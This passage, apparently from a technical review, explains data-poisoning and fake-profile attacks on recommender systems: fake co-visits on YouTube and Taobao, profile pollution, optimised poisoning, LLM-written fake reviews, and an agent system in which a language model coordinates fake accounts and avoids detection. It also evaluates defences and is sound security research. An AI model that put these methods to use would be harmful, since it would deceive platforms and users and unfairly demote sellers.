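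The segment attack strongly links the target to a few chosen items because its fake profiles rate those items high and the others low. Suppose a profile gives 5 to the target and three horror films, and 1 to 16 other films. Its average rating is 1.8, so the target and the horror films are each 3.2 above average, while the others are 0.8 below. The item-item method measures the similarity of two films by multiplying these differences and adding up the results across users. This profile contributes 3.2 × 3.2 = +10.2 to the link between the target and each horror film, and 3.2 × −0.8 = −2.6 to the link between the target and each of the others. An average-type profile with an average rating of 3.6 would contribute only 1.4 × 0.6 = +0.8 to the link between the target and a film it rated 4.2. The method then rescales the totals, so the similarities differ by less than these figures, but the segment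 profile still separates the horror films from the others much more sharply.

Mobasher and colleagues tested the idea on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They picked five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They wanted to reach every user who had given at least three of these a 4 or a 5. They promoted 50 films, one at a time, with fake profiles that gave top ratings to the horror films and the film being promoted, and the lowest rating to the filler films.

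Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that about ten fake profiles, or 1% of the number of users, raised item-item predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 points. Among these users, the attack was more effective than the average attack, which requires far more knowledge. Its effect across all users was unremarkable, but that would matter little to an attacker promoting a horror film. A narrow attack may also be safer for the attacker, since people who receive absurd recommendations are more likely to complain.

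The test favoured the attack, because the same films defined the audience and appeared in the fake profiles. When Mobasher and colleagues widened the audience to people who liked any two of the five films, the effect was smaller but still strong. They also got similar results with a group of Harrison Ford films, so the finding isn't specific to horror fans.

The segment attack's fake profiles had a larger effect on the user-user system than on the item-item one, even among the horror fans. But the attack showed that item-item methods had seemed safe in 2004 partly because of which attacks Lam and Riedl had tried. Mobasher, Burke and two colleagues went further in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), where they concluded from more extensive simulations that both methods were "highly vulnerable to specific attack models".

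The DePaul group had more success with methods that don't compare individual rows or columns directly. Williams and colleagues tried one that sorts users into overlapping groups and makes predictions from each group's combined profile, so a fake user's ratings count only as part of a larger total. In the horror test it resisted small attacks better than the item-item method did. The attack's effect levelled off once the fakes exceeded 5% of the number of users, but kept growing under the item-item method. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* later gave theoretical support for looking beyond nearest-neighbour methods, showing that they can be highly susceptible to manipulation while certain classes of linear method are relatively robust.

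## Fake co-visits on YouTube and fake clicks on Taobao

The MovieLens attacks of 2004 added false ratings to a stored copy of the data. Many sites instead base recommendations on what people view, as Amazon did on Pat Robertson's page, and false views can be easier to supply than false ratings because some sites count visitors who have no account. In the 2010s, two groups of researchers sent false views to YouTube, Amazon and other live services, and both reported changing what those services recommended. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, and the later one lacked a comparison to show how much the recommendations would have changed anyway. The evidence about real attackers comes from Chinese online shopping, where sellers have used fake clicks to link poor products to popular ones.

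### How shared views become recommendations

A simple count of how many people viewed two items together, like the one in the Amazon example, would put the most popular items on almost every page, because so many people have seen them. Co-visitation recommenders therefore adjust the count for popularity before they list an item's strongest partners. In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, wrote the score for items i and j as:

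s(i, j) = w(i, j) ÷ f(w(i), w(j))

Here w(i, j) is the number of co-visits, and w(i) and w(j) are the items' total views. In the version YouTube's engineers published, f multiplies the two totals. Amazon's published method amounts to taking the square root of that product.

Suppose Eve has a video with 1,000 views and wants it to appear on another video's page. She has to beat the weakest video already on that page's list. Video A is obscure and Video B is popular, and neither has any co-visits with Eve's video yet:

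| | Page of Video A | Page of Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the video itself | 500 | 100,000 |
| Views of the weakest video on its list | 400 | 40,000 |
| Co-visits between the two | 20 | 16,000 |
| Fake co-visits Eve needs, product formula | 53 | 667 |
| Fake co-visits Eve needs, square-root formula | 33 | 7,280 |

Under the product formula, the views of Video A appear in both scores being compared, so they cancel out. The comparison then depends only on the share of each rival video's views that are co-visits with Video A. For the weakest video on the list, that share is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Eve needs 53 fake co-visits to pass it, because each one also counts as a view of her video, and 53 out of 1,053 is just over 5%. On Video B's page the share to beat is 40%, so she needs 667 fake co-visits.

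The host page's popularity cancels out of the square-root formula too. Popular pages are hard to attack because the videos on their lists tend to be popular as well and share many views with the page. The square-root formula penalises popularity less, so Eve has to match more of her rival's 16,000 co-visits on Video B's page.

The product formula is easy to exploit with a video that has few views. A new video with ten views could get onto Video B's list with seven fake co-visits, since 7 of its 17 views, or 41%, would then be co-visits. YouTube's published system dealt with this by excluding videos whose total views fell below a threshold.

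Yang and colleagues define anchor items as the pages where an attacker wants the target to appear. Anchors differ in how many fake co-visits they require and how many visitors they are expected to bring, so the method chooses the set with the most expected visitors for a fixed number of fake co-visits. In a simulated system of 100,000 items, this worked better than choosing the most popular anchors or random ones. An attacker who could see only the recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew every count.

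### Polluting one person's history in 2013

An attacker can also alter one person's history instead of the shared counts, which is the profile pollution described earlier. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) tried this on YouTube, Google and Amazon in *Take This Personally*. They used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site without the visitor noticing. If the visitor is logged in to YouTube, for example, YouTube may add a video they never watched to their history.

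To promote a target video, the researchers added "seed" videos that YouTube associated with it to the victim's history. They didn't add the target itself, because YouTube would not recommend a video already in that history. At the time, a list of 20 to 40 suggestions beside a playing video contained at most two based on the person's own history, and the researchers counted a success if a target took at least one of those places.

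In the first test, they promoted videos from 100 popular channels to newly created accounts and checked the suggestions beside 114 videos. The promoted videos appeared every time and took both places. New accounts are easy to attack, though, because they have no genuine history to offset the false one.

A second test used a new channel with two short videos. Volunteers watched one after the other to create a link between them, which took fewer than 70 views of each. After the attack, YouTube recommended the target video to the polluted accounts beside all 114 videos, and listed it first beside 80 of them. Xing and colleagues also checked new accounts that they hadn't polluted and found none of their own videos in the suggestions, which makes it hard to attribute the result to chance or to a sudden rise in the video's popularity.

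The attack was less reliable on real people's accounts. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 (64%) saw at least one target video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. The targets came from an existing channel whose videos had about 2,000 views each, so YouTube was unlikely to recommend them without the attack. However, the paper doesn't describe any check of what YouTube was suggesting to the volunteers beforehand. Ten volunteers shared their histories, and those who had watched more tended to be harder to influence. There were clear exceptions, including an account with almost 3,500 past views on which the attack worked nearly 80% of the time.

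On Google, the researchers injected searches to raise particular websites in a person's later search results. They tested a short-lived form of personalisation, based on the last few searches, and a lasting form based on the whole search history:

| Original position of the website | Short-lived effect | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| First page, below the top result: moved up | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
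| Second or third page: moved to the first page | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |

The short-lived effect ended after four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. The figures for the lasting effect are low even though the test was generous. For each website, the researchers tried 25 random sets of search terms and counted a success if any set raised the site and kept it there for 20 more searches. Of 100 sites that the lasting kind of attack had successfully promoted, 72 kept their position after 60 unrelated searches.

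Amazon's home page recommended products based on what a visitor had recently viewed or searched for. The researchers promoted about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products, but only 5% of gift cards, a category in which Amazon seemed to favour its own. Unpopular products were harder to promote with false views, probably because Amazon had few records linking them to other products. Adding a false search was very direct because one of Amazon's lists showed the top results for the visitor's latest search. For example, searching for the exact name of a juicer could put that juicer on the home page.

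These attacks affected only people whose browsers had loaded the attacker's page. This reduced the harm the experiment could do, but it also limits what the experiment shows about large-scale manipulation. The attacks relied on services accepting forged requests, and Xing and colleagues called their specific attacks "fragile" because each service could block them with fairly simple changes.

### Changing everyone's recommendations in 2017

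Yang and colleagues wanted to change the lists that every visitor sees, so they did not need to interfere with anyone's browser. Their software repeatedly opened pairs of pages in the same session on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. For each service they chose 40 target items at random, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. To demote an item, the software promoted the items ranked just below it until they pushed it off the list. The researchers spent about a week estimating popularity and other missing information, then ran the attacks for three weeks from a single computer.

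An attack on an anchor page counted as a success if it made the target appear in the visible part of the list or, for demotion, disappear from it. The results were strongest on YouTube, where a promoted video appeared on the pages of more than 200 anchor videos on average. Over half of the attempts there succeeded, for both promotion and demotion.

The researchers report that the anchor videos for each promoted target had over 600,000 views between them. This figure counts views the anchor videos had already received, not how many times anyone saw the target on their pages. The average was roughly 3,000 views per anchor, consistent with the researchers' choice of videos with between 500 and 10,000 views, since popular ones would have needed more computing power than they had. The attack reached many pages with few views, and nobody measured how many people then watched the targets.

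On eBay, the attack reached fewer pages and succeeded on a smaller share of those it tried. Yang and colleagues attribute this to eBay hiding view counts, which they had to estimate from purchases and reviews. In early trials, eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers created ten accounts. On Yelp, promoted restaurants appeared on more than 20 other restaurants' pages on average. On LinkedIn, where the items were people, the attack added each promoted person to about 15 other people's pages.

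The results of the Amazon test apply only to products that kept selling slowly. Amazon based a product's list on views only if the product had fewer than about five purchases in a certain period. Once a product sold better, Amazon switched to a list based on purchases, which would have been expensive to fake. Yang and colleagues left out products whose lists changed in this way.

The paper reports no control group, such as similar pairs of items that received no fake co-visits, to show how often one item joins or leaves another's list anyway. This matters because the researchers chose anchors with similar keywords or in the same category as the target, where the target is most likely to appear even without fake co-visits. The demotion results are especially hard to interpret, since a video can drop off a list for many reasons.

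Other evidence suggests that the fake co-visits had an effect. Attacking more popular anchors took more fake co-visits, as the formula predicts. In a separate YouTube test, the researchers created 25 accounts, gave each a viewing history, and tried to get a randomly chosen video into the accounts' personal recommendations. The share of accounts that received the video rose with the number of fake co-visits. Ordinary changes in the lists would also have to be very frequent to put a random video on 200 pages within three weeks. The attack probably worked on YouTube, but the success rate may include some changes that would have happened without it.

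Yang and colleagues said they knew of no way to get their results without affecting the live services. They kept the tests small, reported the attacks to the companies and confirmed that the work was exempt from ethics board review. They discuss the risks to the companies and to the people who saw altered recommendations, but say little about the sellers, restaurants and people they demoted, who may have lost some attention to rivals. They also couldn't simply undo the experiment because, as they note, an attacker can't remove co-visits that a service has recorded.

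### Later tests and web injection

When the 2017 paper appeared, Google researchers had already described a new neural network system for personal recommendations on YouTube, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. Gong later studied attacks on this type of recommender with Huang, Mu and colleagues in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021).

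Nobody seems to have repeated either live test exactly. The closest attempt, *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), tested YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the Chinese app store 360 App Market. Web injection means altering an unencrypted web page on its way to the reader. For instance, someone who controls a café's wireless router could add code to a news page that makes the reader's browser open YouTube videos in the background. If the reader is logged in to YouTube, the site would record the views as theirs. A busy router could supply false views from many real people's accounts, which would look more convincing than thousands of views from one computer.

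Zhang and colleagues built working versions on a personal computer, a router and a proxy server (a machine that passes web traffic between users and sites), but didn't use them on the public. Their private router polluted only the histories of accounts they had created, while a separate program sent fake co-visits directly to the four services. The study shows that web injection is possible, but it provides no evidence that criminals have used it to change recommendations. Operators of some wireless hotspots had used the same technique to insert advertisements into web pages.

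The fake co-visits ran for a week in most of the tests. Before each attack, the researchers checked that the target was not already on the anchor's list. They then looked for it both in the list shown to visitors in general and in the list shown to the logged-in account that had made the visits:

| Service | Successes in the general list | Successes in the account's own list |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average, across nine accounts |
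| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The 7% success rate on YouTube is far below the rate of over half reported in 2017. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YouTube could detect some of the fakes, but they also point out that they hadn't deliberately chosen unpopular videos. Their anchor videos averaged 2.4 million views, whereas the 2017 anchors had at most 10,000. Their seven successful anchors averaged about 76,000. The two results are therefore compatible even if YouTube's defences had not improved. The Yelp results also differ, but the 2017 team used several registered accounts, while the test of Yelp's general list used anonymous visits.

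This study reports no untreated pairs either, and one of its tests shows why they are needed. Using nine accounts, the researchers liked and briefly commented on both videos in each of 100 pairs. In 15 pairs, the target then appeared on the anchor's general list. The anchors in those pairs averaged three million views, so nine accounts seem unlikely to have had so much influence unless YouTube gave likes and comments enormous weight. The researchers had matched targets to similar anchors, so some targets might have appeared within the week anyway. If ordinary changes in recommendations could produce several successes in 100, they could also account for much of the 7% from fake co-visits.

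The timing raises a similar doubt. Yang and colleagues' attacks had taken 24 to 48 hours to affect the lists, but in the later study, four of the seven successes on YouTube and nine of the 15 on Taobao came on the first day. Both services may have updated their lists faster than the ones tested earlier, or the attack may not have caused some of these changes. The result for 360 App Market is much harder to attribute to other causes, because 41 of 50 targets appeared, most of them within two days.

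Web injection has probably become harder since then. Zhang and colleagues note that encrypting the connection between a website and its readers makes it almost impossible to alter a page in transit, and many sites still lacked encryption when they wrote. Encryption does not stop an attacker who opens the two pages from their own accounts.

Much of the later research on these ideas has used stored data. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests profile pollution on five datasets. It assumes that the attacker can add items to every user's history, knows the recommendation model, and finishes before the model starts training. The 2013 researchers, by contrast, had to get YouTube to record a false view in a particular person's history, then wait to see what it recommended. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks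 on Recommender Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can see only some users' behaviour and doesn't know the model. It also uses stored data, from three datasets, so its results can't show whether a live service would have noticed the fake users.

### Sellers who tie their products to popular ones

Sellers on Taobao, which is part of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, have a reason to fake co-visits with popular products because those products' pages, though expensive to attack, have many visitors who are already shopping. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which attackers create fake clicks on both a popular product and a low-quality one. The recommender then treats the two as related and shows the low-quality product to people interested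 in the popular one.

This is the same basic method as in the 2017 experiment, but used for profit. The clicks often come from groups of hired workers. Suppose a seller pays 300 people to open the page of a best-selling phone and then the page of the seller's own badly made phone case. Each visit looks like ordinary shopping, and a phone case is a sensible recommendation for someone buying a phone, so an outsider would have little reason to suspect the recommendation.

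A group of fake clickers is easier to spot than any one of its members. If a seller reuses the same workers for several jobs, the records will show many accounts that clicked the same few popular products and the same few obscure ones. In a table of users and products, these clicks form an unusually full block. Software can search for such blocks without any information about the products. Genuine shoppers can also produce them, for example when a celebrity recommends several items to fans, so a block is a reason to investigate rather than proof of fraud.

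Li and colleagues analysed the characteristics of the attackers' clicks and used them to design a set of detection techniques. They report that the techniques quickly and effectively found large-scale fake clicks in real e-commerce data. They knew of no earlier published research on detecting this attack. Their work is better evidence of real manipulation than any of the live tests, because the clicks were made by people trying to sell things, not by researchers.

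How much fraud such a study can establish depends on how clicks were labelled as fake. A seller's payment records or a worker's admission would be strong evidence. Labels from a platform's existing fraud filter are weaker, because a new detector can score well by repeating the filter's mistakes, and attackers that both miss go uncounted. Researchers also can't infer how common the attack is from a detector's accuracy unless the data are a fair sample of the platform's traffic.

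Finding the fake clicks also doesn't show that they changed any recommendations or purchases. Alibaba could check both, since it has the recommender and the sales records that outsiders lack.

*Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes sellers who recruit people through crowdsourcing sites to search for a product, browse, click on it and add it to their favourites. Many shopping search engines treat favourites as a sign of popularity, so the sellers hope to move up the results. Most of the time, these workers are normal customers of the same site. Removing their accounts would delete genuine shopping records along with the false ones, so the site has to work out which of their actions sellers paid for.

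## Fake profiles designed by optimisation and by language models

The fake profiles described so far followed recipes people had devised, such as giving top ratings to best-sellers or opening two product pages in a row. Since about 2016, researchers have also used software to search for the fake behaviour that would promote an item most. The newest attacks use language models to write reviews or direct a whole group of fake accounts. Some of them work with very few accounts, but the tests use stored datasets, and the promoted item often reaches fewer than one user in a hundred.

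### A problem inside a problem

An attacker can only judge a set of fake profiles by what the recommender does after training on them, and every change to the profiles leads to a slightly different trained model. Tang and colleagues wrote this in 2020 as two problems, one inside the other:

choose X̂ to minimise L_attack(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(X, θ) + L_train(X̂, θ)

X is the real users' data, X̂ is the fake users' data, and θ is all the numbers the model learns. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the model fits the real and fake data together. In the outer problem, the attacker minimises L_attack, a penalty that falls as the target item rises in real users' rankings.

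Tang and colleagues' penalty for each real user is −log(e^t ÷ Σ e^s), where t is the model's score for the target and the sum runs over the scores s of every item. Suppose a shop has three items, and for Alice the model gives scores of 2 and 1 to the two ordinary items and 0 to the target. The target's share, which is the fraction inside the logarithm, is 1 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.09, so the penalty is 2.41. If the fake data raise the target's score to 2, its share rises to 0.42 and the penalty falls to 0.86. The attacker adds up these penalties over all real users.

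An attacker cannot try every possible set of fake profiles. In Tang and colleagues' toy experiment, 100 fake users could each click or not click on 300 items. That allows 2^30,000 combinations, a number with more than 9,000 digits, and the attacker would have to train a new model for each one.

The usual alternative is gradient descent. The attacker starts with arbitrary fake clicks, works out how a small change to each would affect the penalty, and adjusts them all to reduce it. She then retrains the model and repeats the process. Tang and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, with 100 training steps in each.

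Working out the effect of a small change to a fake profile takes a lot of computation. In matrix factorisation, a fake user's clicks affect Alice's predictions only indirectly, by changing the items' lists of numbers during training. An exact calculation therefore has to go back through every training step, using a saved copy of the model from each. For a model with ten million numbers and 100 steps, that means storing a billion numbers to make one round of adjustments. Tang and colleagues found that earlier studies had left out this indirect effect.

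### Cheaper approximations

One shortcut is to go back through only the last few training steps. On the toy dataset, the full calculation put the target in the top ten for 57% of real users. Going back through about 5% of the steps put it there for 37%. These figures are high because the attacker knew the model and all the data, and because a tenth of all users were fake.

Tang and colleagues also tried a surrogate model that takes the fake clicks as a direct input to its predictions. The attacker can then roughly estimate how the clicks affect those predictions without going back through the training, although the attack was weaker. Going back through some of the training steps improved the attack, but using all of them did not give the best result, perhaps because a little error in the estimate helps the search avoid getting stuck.

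An attacker who can't obtain the real model has to design fake profiles against a surrogate model and hope they also work on the real one. Tang and colleagues criticised earlier optimisation studies for testing each attack on the same model it was designed for. An attack that succeeds in that test may fail on a different model.

Another approach concentrates on the real users who most influence the model's predictions for the target item. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) identifies these users with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's predictions would change if one rating were missing, without retraining the model. The estimate depends on how strongly the rating pulls on the model's parameters and how easily those parameters move. Adding up the effects of a user's ratings gives that user's influence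 on the target item. The attack then designs its fake profiles one at a time to get the target recommended to the most influential users.

Fang and colleagues reported that when fake users made up 0.5% of the users in a Yelp dataset, a randomly chosen item was recommended to 150 times as many people as before the attack. An ordinary item is initially recommended to very few people, so even a large multiple can still mean a small share of users.

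Profiles designed only to promote an item may also look odd, a weakness that generative models address. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces fake profiles while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) extends this method to recommenders that also use details such as age, gender or occupation. The attack copies these details from real users and generates ratings to match. It also needs a surrogate to check whether the profiles promote the target. Retraining the surrogate after every batch would be slow, so Wang and Du tried leaving it unchanged and got comparable results with much less computing.

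### IndirectAD: promoting one item through another

Critics of this research often object that an attacker would need to control at least 1% of a site's users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce that to 0.05%, or 500 accounts. The 1% figure was already a little out of date, because Fang and colleagues had reported results with 0.5%.

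IndirectAD promotes a target item through a trigger item, which is easier to recommend to the intended audience than the target. Suppose Eve wants crime-fiction readers to see an obscure cookbook. Little in their records connects them to it, but a detective novel would be easy to promote to them. If Eve's fake accounts include both books, the model learns to treat the two as related, and promoting the novel also promotes the cookbook. The fake clicks on Taobao linked poor products to popular ones in much the same way, but IndirectAD uses software to choose the trigger item and promotes that item as well.

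The software chooses the trigger by briefly promoting each candidate on a surrogate and picking the one that responds best. It then adjusts the other items in the fake profiles to promote both the trigger and the target. In the book test, choosing the trigger by a simpler measure of its popularity with the audience had less than half the effect on matrix factorisation.

Mao and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon data about books and art supplies, games from the online shop Steam, and films from MovieLens. They used matrix factorisation as the surrogate and attacked three recommenders: matrix factorisation and two neural networks. The attacker could see only half of the users. In the main test, the aim was to reach a group of people with similar histories, and the comparison was with Tang and colleagues' attack. These are the results for matrix factorisation, as the share of the group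 with the target in their top 20:

| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Books | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Art supplies | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Art supplies | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Games | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| Films | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
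| Films | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The first row for each dataset is the 0.1% test and the second is the 0.05% test. Mao and colleagues calculated these percentages from the half of the users that the attacker could see, so the fake accounts' share of the whole dataset was smaller. In the book data, five fake accounts among almost 22,000 users is about 0.02%.

It is impressive that so few accounts had any effect, but they didn't reach many people. The main results for books are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the target group had 1,050 members. If so, ten fake accounts put the book in front of 12 people, and five accounts reached four people. The film results at the lowest budget aren't convincing, because the two runs without an attack differ by almost half a percentage point, which is more than the single fake account added.

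The attack also did worse when the target users were a random third of the total, because people with varied tastes are less likely to share a good trigger. With five accounts on the book data, it reached only 0.01% of the target users through matrix factorisation and 0.33% through one of the neural networks.

IndirectAD's advantage over Tang and colleagues' attack looks smaller in a later comparison in the same paper, which again used the book data, matrix factorisation and randomly chosen target users. With ten accounts, IndirectAD reached 0.74% of the target users and the older attack 0.31%. With five, the figures were 0.19% and 0.15%, a gap well within the variation between runs. In the earlier test on random users, the older attack had scored zero with both five and ten accounts. The trigger therefore seems to help with ten accounts, but the evidence with five is mixed.

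Mao and colleagues warn against taking their results as direct evidence about large commercial platforms. The tests leave out the cost of creating accounts and a platform's checks for bots, unnatural timing and connected groups of accounts. They also don't show that the percentage would stay the same on a bigger site. Even if five accounts can influence a dataset of 22,000 users, 500 might not influence a service with a million more accounts and far more behaviour per item.

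### Generated profiles and written reviews

*Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DLDA, an attack that creates fake profiles with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, then creates new ones by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. In DLDA, the model uses the target item and a real user who has interacted with it as guides to generate a list of numbers that a recommender might learn for a user. The software then turns the list into a set of items that such a user might choose.

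Profiles generated to promote the same item tend to resemble each other, which could make them easier to detect. DLDA therefore adds a penalty for fake users that are too similar. It also varies the number of items in each fake profile, since this number varies among real users.

Qiao and colleagues tested DLDA on two MovieLens datasets and the Chinese film site Douban, against five recommenders, with 1% of users fake and five items to promote. In their most striking MovieLens result, the hit ratio for lists of 50 items was 0.39% with the best earlier attack and 0.83% with DLDA, a relative improvement of 112.82%. Other gains were much smaller. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, one recommender's hit ratio was 3.43% without an attack, 3.63% with the best earlier attack and 3.67% with DLDA.

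Some recommenders use review text to learn what people like and what a product offers, so attackers can also manipulate them with fake reviews. Yang and colleagues designed an attack called RAGAN that gives each fake rating a matching review. It finds real reviews of similar-looking products with the same star rating, favouring those with more detail about the product. A language model then uses them as examples to write a new review in a randomly chosen style, such as that of someone who cares mainly about price. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

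The hit ratios are far higher than those for IndirectAD or DLDA. When 3% of users in Amazon's musical instruments data were fake, a recommender that reads reviews put the target in the top ten for 56% of users, up from zero. With 0.5% fake users, the figure was 33%. Removing the example reviews from the language model's instructions cut the 56% to 41%, so the quality of the writing seems to matter.

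But the dataset was tiny, with 1,429 users and 900 products, which averaged about 11 reviews each. At 3%, the attack added 43 five-star reviews to the target product, almost four times that average. That many new reviews would be conspicuous in a small shop, and they would have much less influence on a product that already had thousands.

RAGAN also did well against recommenders that ignore reviews. On the same data, it reached 63% of users through matrix factorisation, compared with 48% for the best attack without reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate, which used the reviews while designing the ratings and so modelled people's tastes better.

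### A group of agents that changes tactics

In all these attacks, the software finishes designing the profiles before anyone submits them. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) tests a system called AGAS that instead changes its approach during the attack. A language model coordinates the fake accounts and gives each one a role for the next round. Some accounts explore by rating ordinary items, some promote the target, some only keep up a normal appearance, and others do nothing. The model tracks the target's position in the recommendations the fake accounts receive, and slows the attack if progress stalls or the accounts begin to look too alike.

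Agents here produce the false behaviour. This is different from planting instructions for an AI assistant to read, which a later section covers.

Nguyen and colleagues tested AGAS on six public datasets and 11 recommenders. For unpopular items on the smaller MovieLens dataset, AGAS raised the top-ten hit ratio under matrix factorisation from 0.18% to 4.0%. The best competing method, which also used a language model to plan the attack, reached 1.4%. On Amazon data, AGAS raised the ratio from 0.04% to 1.6%. AGAS needed about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) to get an item into the top ten. The competing method needed millions of tokens, and some of the older methods took hours of training.

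AGAS's advantage over other agents shrank in a separate test in which every attack used the same language model. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS achieved 4.2% and the same rival 3.5%. Both did much worse with a small model, so some of the danger comes from the agents' general ability rather than from how AGAS coordinates them. Agents available in December 2026 are considerably stronger than Opus 4.5 and might do better.

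These experiments used a simulated platform. AGAS measures how the target's rank changes after each round of fake activity, for up to 18 rounds. On a live service, the rank might take days to respond, and real users' behaviour might also move it in the meantime. AGAS also estimates how many of its actions the platform has ignored or discounted, but a real service that discards fake clicks has no reason to reveal this.

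### How well the defences work

The simplest detectors measure how much an account's ratings differ from other people's, often giving more weight to items with few ratings. This works against a crude attack, in which fake accounts give a top rating to a film that everyone else dislikes. It works less well if the attacker rates most items close to their averages and promotes an item that has very few other ratings to compare against.

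Principal component analysis finds the main patterns in how users' ratings vary, such as a liking for horror or for family films. Real people's ratings usually follow some of these patterns. Template-based fakes often don't, because their filler ratings come from averages or random numbers, so detectors using this method flag the accounts that contribute least to the patterns. A generator trained on real profiles can reproduce the patterns and avoid being flagged.

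Graph-based detectors study the connections between accounts and items. One such method starts with a few known fakes and spreads suspicion to other accounts through the items they share. Mao and colleagues tested it on IndirectAD and measured the result with AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The highest score was 0.22, which means the detector usually ranked fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.78, so the low score isn't clear evidence that the attack evades detection.

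The published results for AGAS have the same peculiarity. Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors, including one based on principal components and two designed to find groups. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, the detectors found only 30% to 35% of the fake accounts. The reported accuracy and precision imply that they also flagged more than half of the real users, and that about half of the accounts in the test were fake. No company could use a detector that flagged most of its real customers, so we can't infer from these figures how well a properly adjusted detector would work.

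A detector's usefulness also depends heavily on the ratio of fake to real accounts. Suppose 500 of a site's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of real users. It will flag 400 fakes and 1,990 real users. The site would need further evidence before closing any accounts, even though this detector is much better than those in the AGAS test.

Fake profiles can also be too ordinary. Qiao and colleagues measured how far each account on the smaller MovieLens dataset lay from the centre of the real users. On average, DLDA's fakes were closer to the centre than real users were, and their distances varied less than a tenth as much. Qiao and colleagues present this closeness as a sign of stealth. It would help a single account escape notice, but a batch of new accounts that are all unusually typical might be easier to spot. They tested only about nine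 fakes, too few to settle the question.

An attack's method can also make it detectable. IndirectAD relies on the trigger and target items appearing together, so Mao and colleagues built a simple detector that checks which pairs of items each profile contains. With ten fake profiles, the detector scored an AUC of 0.72 when all of them contained both items. When only 30% did, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack also became weaker, reaching 0.40% of the target users instead of 0.74%. Mao and colleagues suggest that platforms also watch for sudden increases in how often two items occur together, particularly if one is obscure.

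Detectors for written reviews are less developed. Yang and colleagues argued that existing detectors, which mostly examine ratings, weren't suited to RAGAN, so they used other evidence of stealth. This included perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. RAGAN's reviews had lower perplexity than those of an older attack based on GPT-2, which means they read more smoothly. They could still be detected, because unusually predictable text can be a sign that a machine wrote it.

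A platform can also make its model harder to influence without identifying any fake profiles. In adversarial training, it adds small disturbances to the lists of numbers that represent users and items, chosen to do as much damage as possible, and trains the model to rank items well despite them. Disturbances of equal strength for every user can worsen recommendations for people at little risk. Vulnerability-aware adversarial training adjusts the strength for each user, applying more to those whose behaviour the model fits most closely, because attacks tend to affect them most. Mao and colleagues did not test IndirectAD against any robust training and consider this an important question for future work.

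### What the attacker has to know

In these attacks, which researchers often call "black-box", the attacker may still know a great deal about the recommender's users. DLDA starts with a random quarter of all interactions, and IndirectAD with half of the users. AGAS starts with the whole table of real users' behaviour, which it uses to find items that connect the target to other people.

Losing some of the data may not matter much. When Yang and colleagues halved the data available to RAGAN, its hit ratio under matrix factorisation fell only from 63% to 58% on the musical instrument data and from 25% to 24% on Yelp. A surrogate can evidently learn the main patterns from an incomplete sample, provided the sample resembles the rest.

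An outsider would find it hard to get such a sample. Even where Aiolli and colleagues' crawler recovered many of a recommender's neighbourhoods, the standard attacks usually failed. Those attacks used the older templates, so newer methods might still succeed, since they may make better use of limited data. A crawler can also collect only what a site makes public. On a shopping site, it might collect every review but miss the views and purchases that the recommendations are based on.

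Amazon and Steam data are available for research, which Mao and colleagues cite as a reason to think their assumptions are realistic. They acknowledge that data from an unrelated site would probably make the attack less effective. Even data from the target site go out of date as its users and catalogue change. Mao and colleagues tried to allow for this by hiding half of the users from the attacker, but the hidden users came from the same stored dataset, so the test could not include products or tastes that appeared after the attacker copied the data.

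## Fake Twitter trends in Turkey, and rankings that change over time

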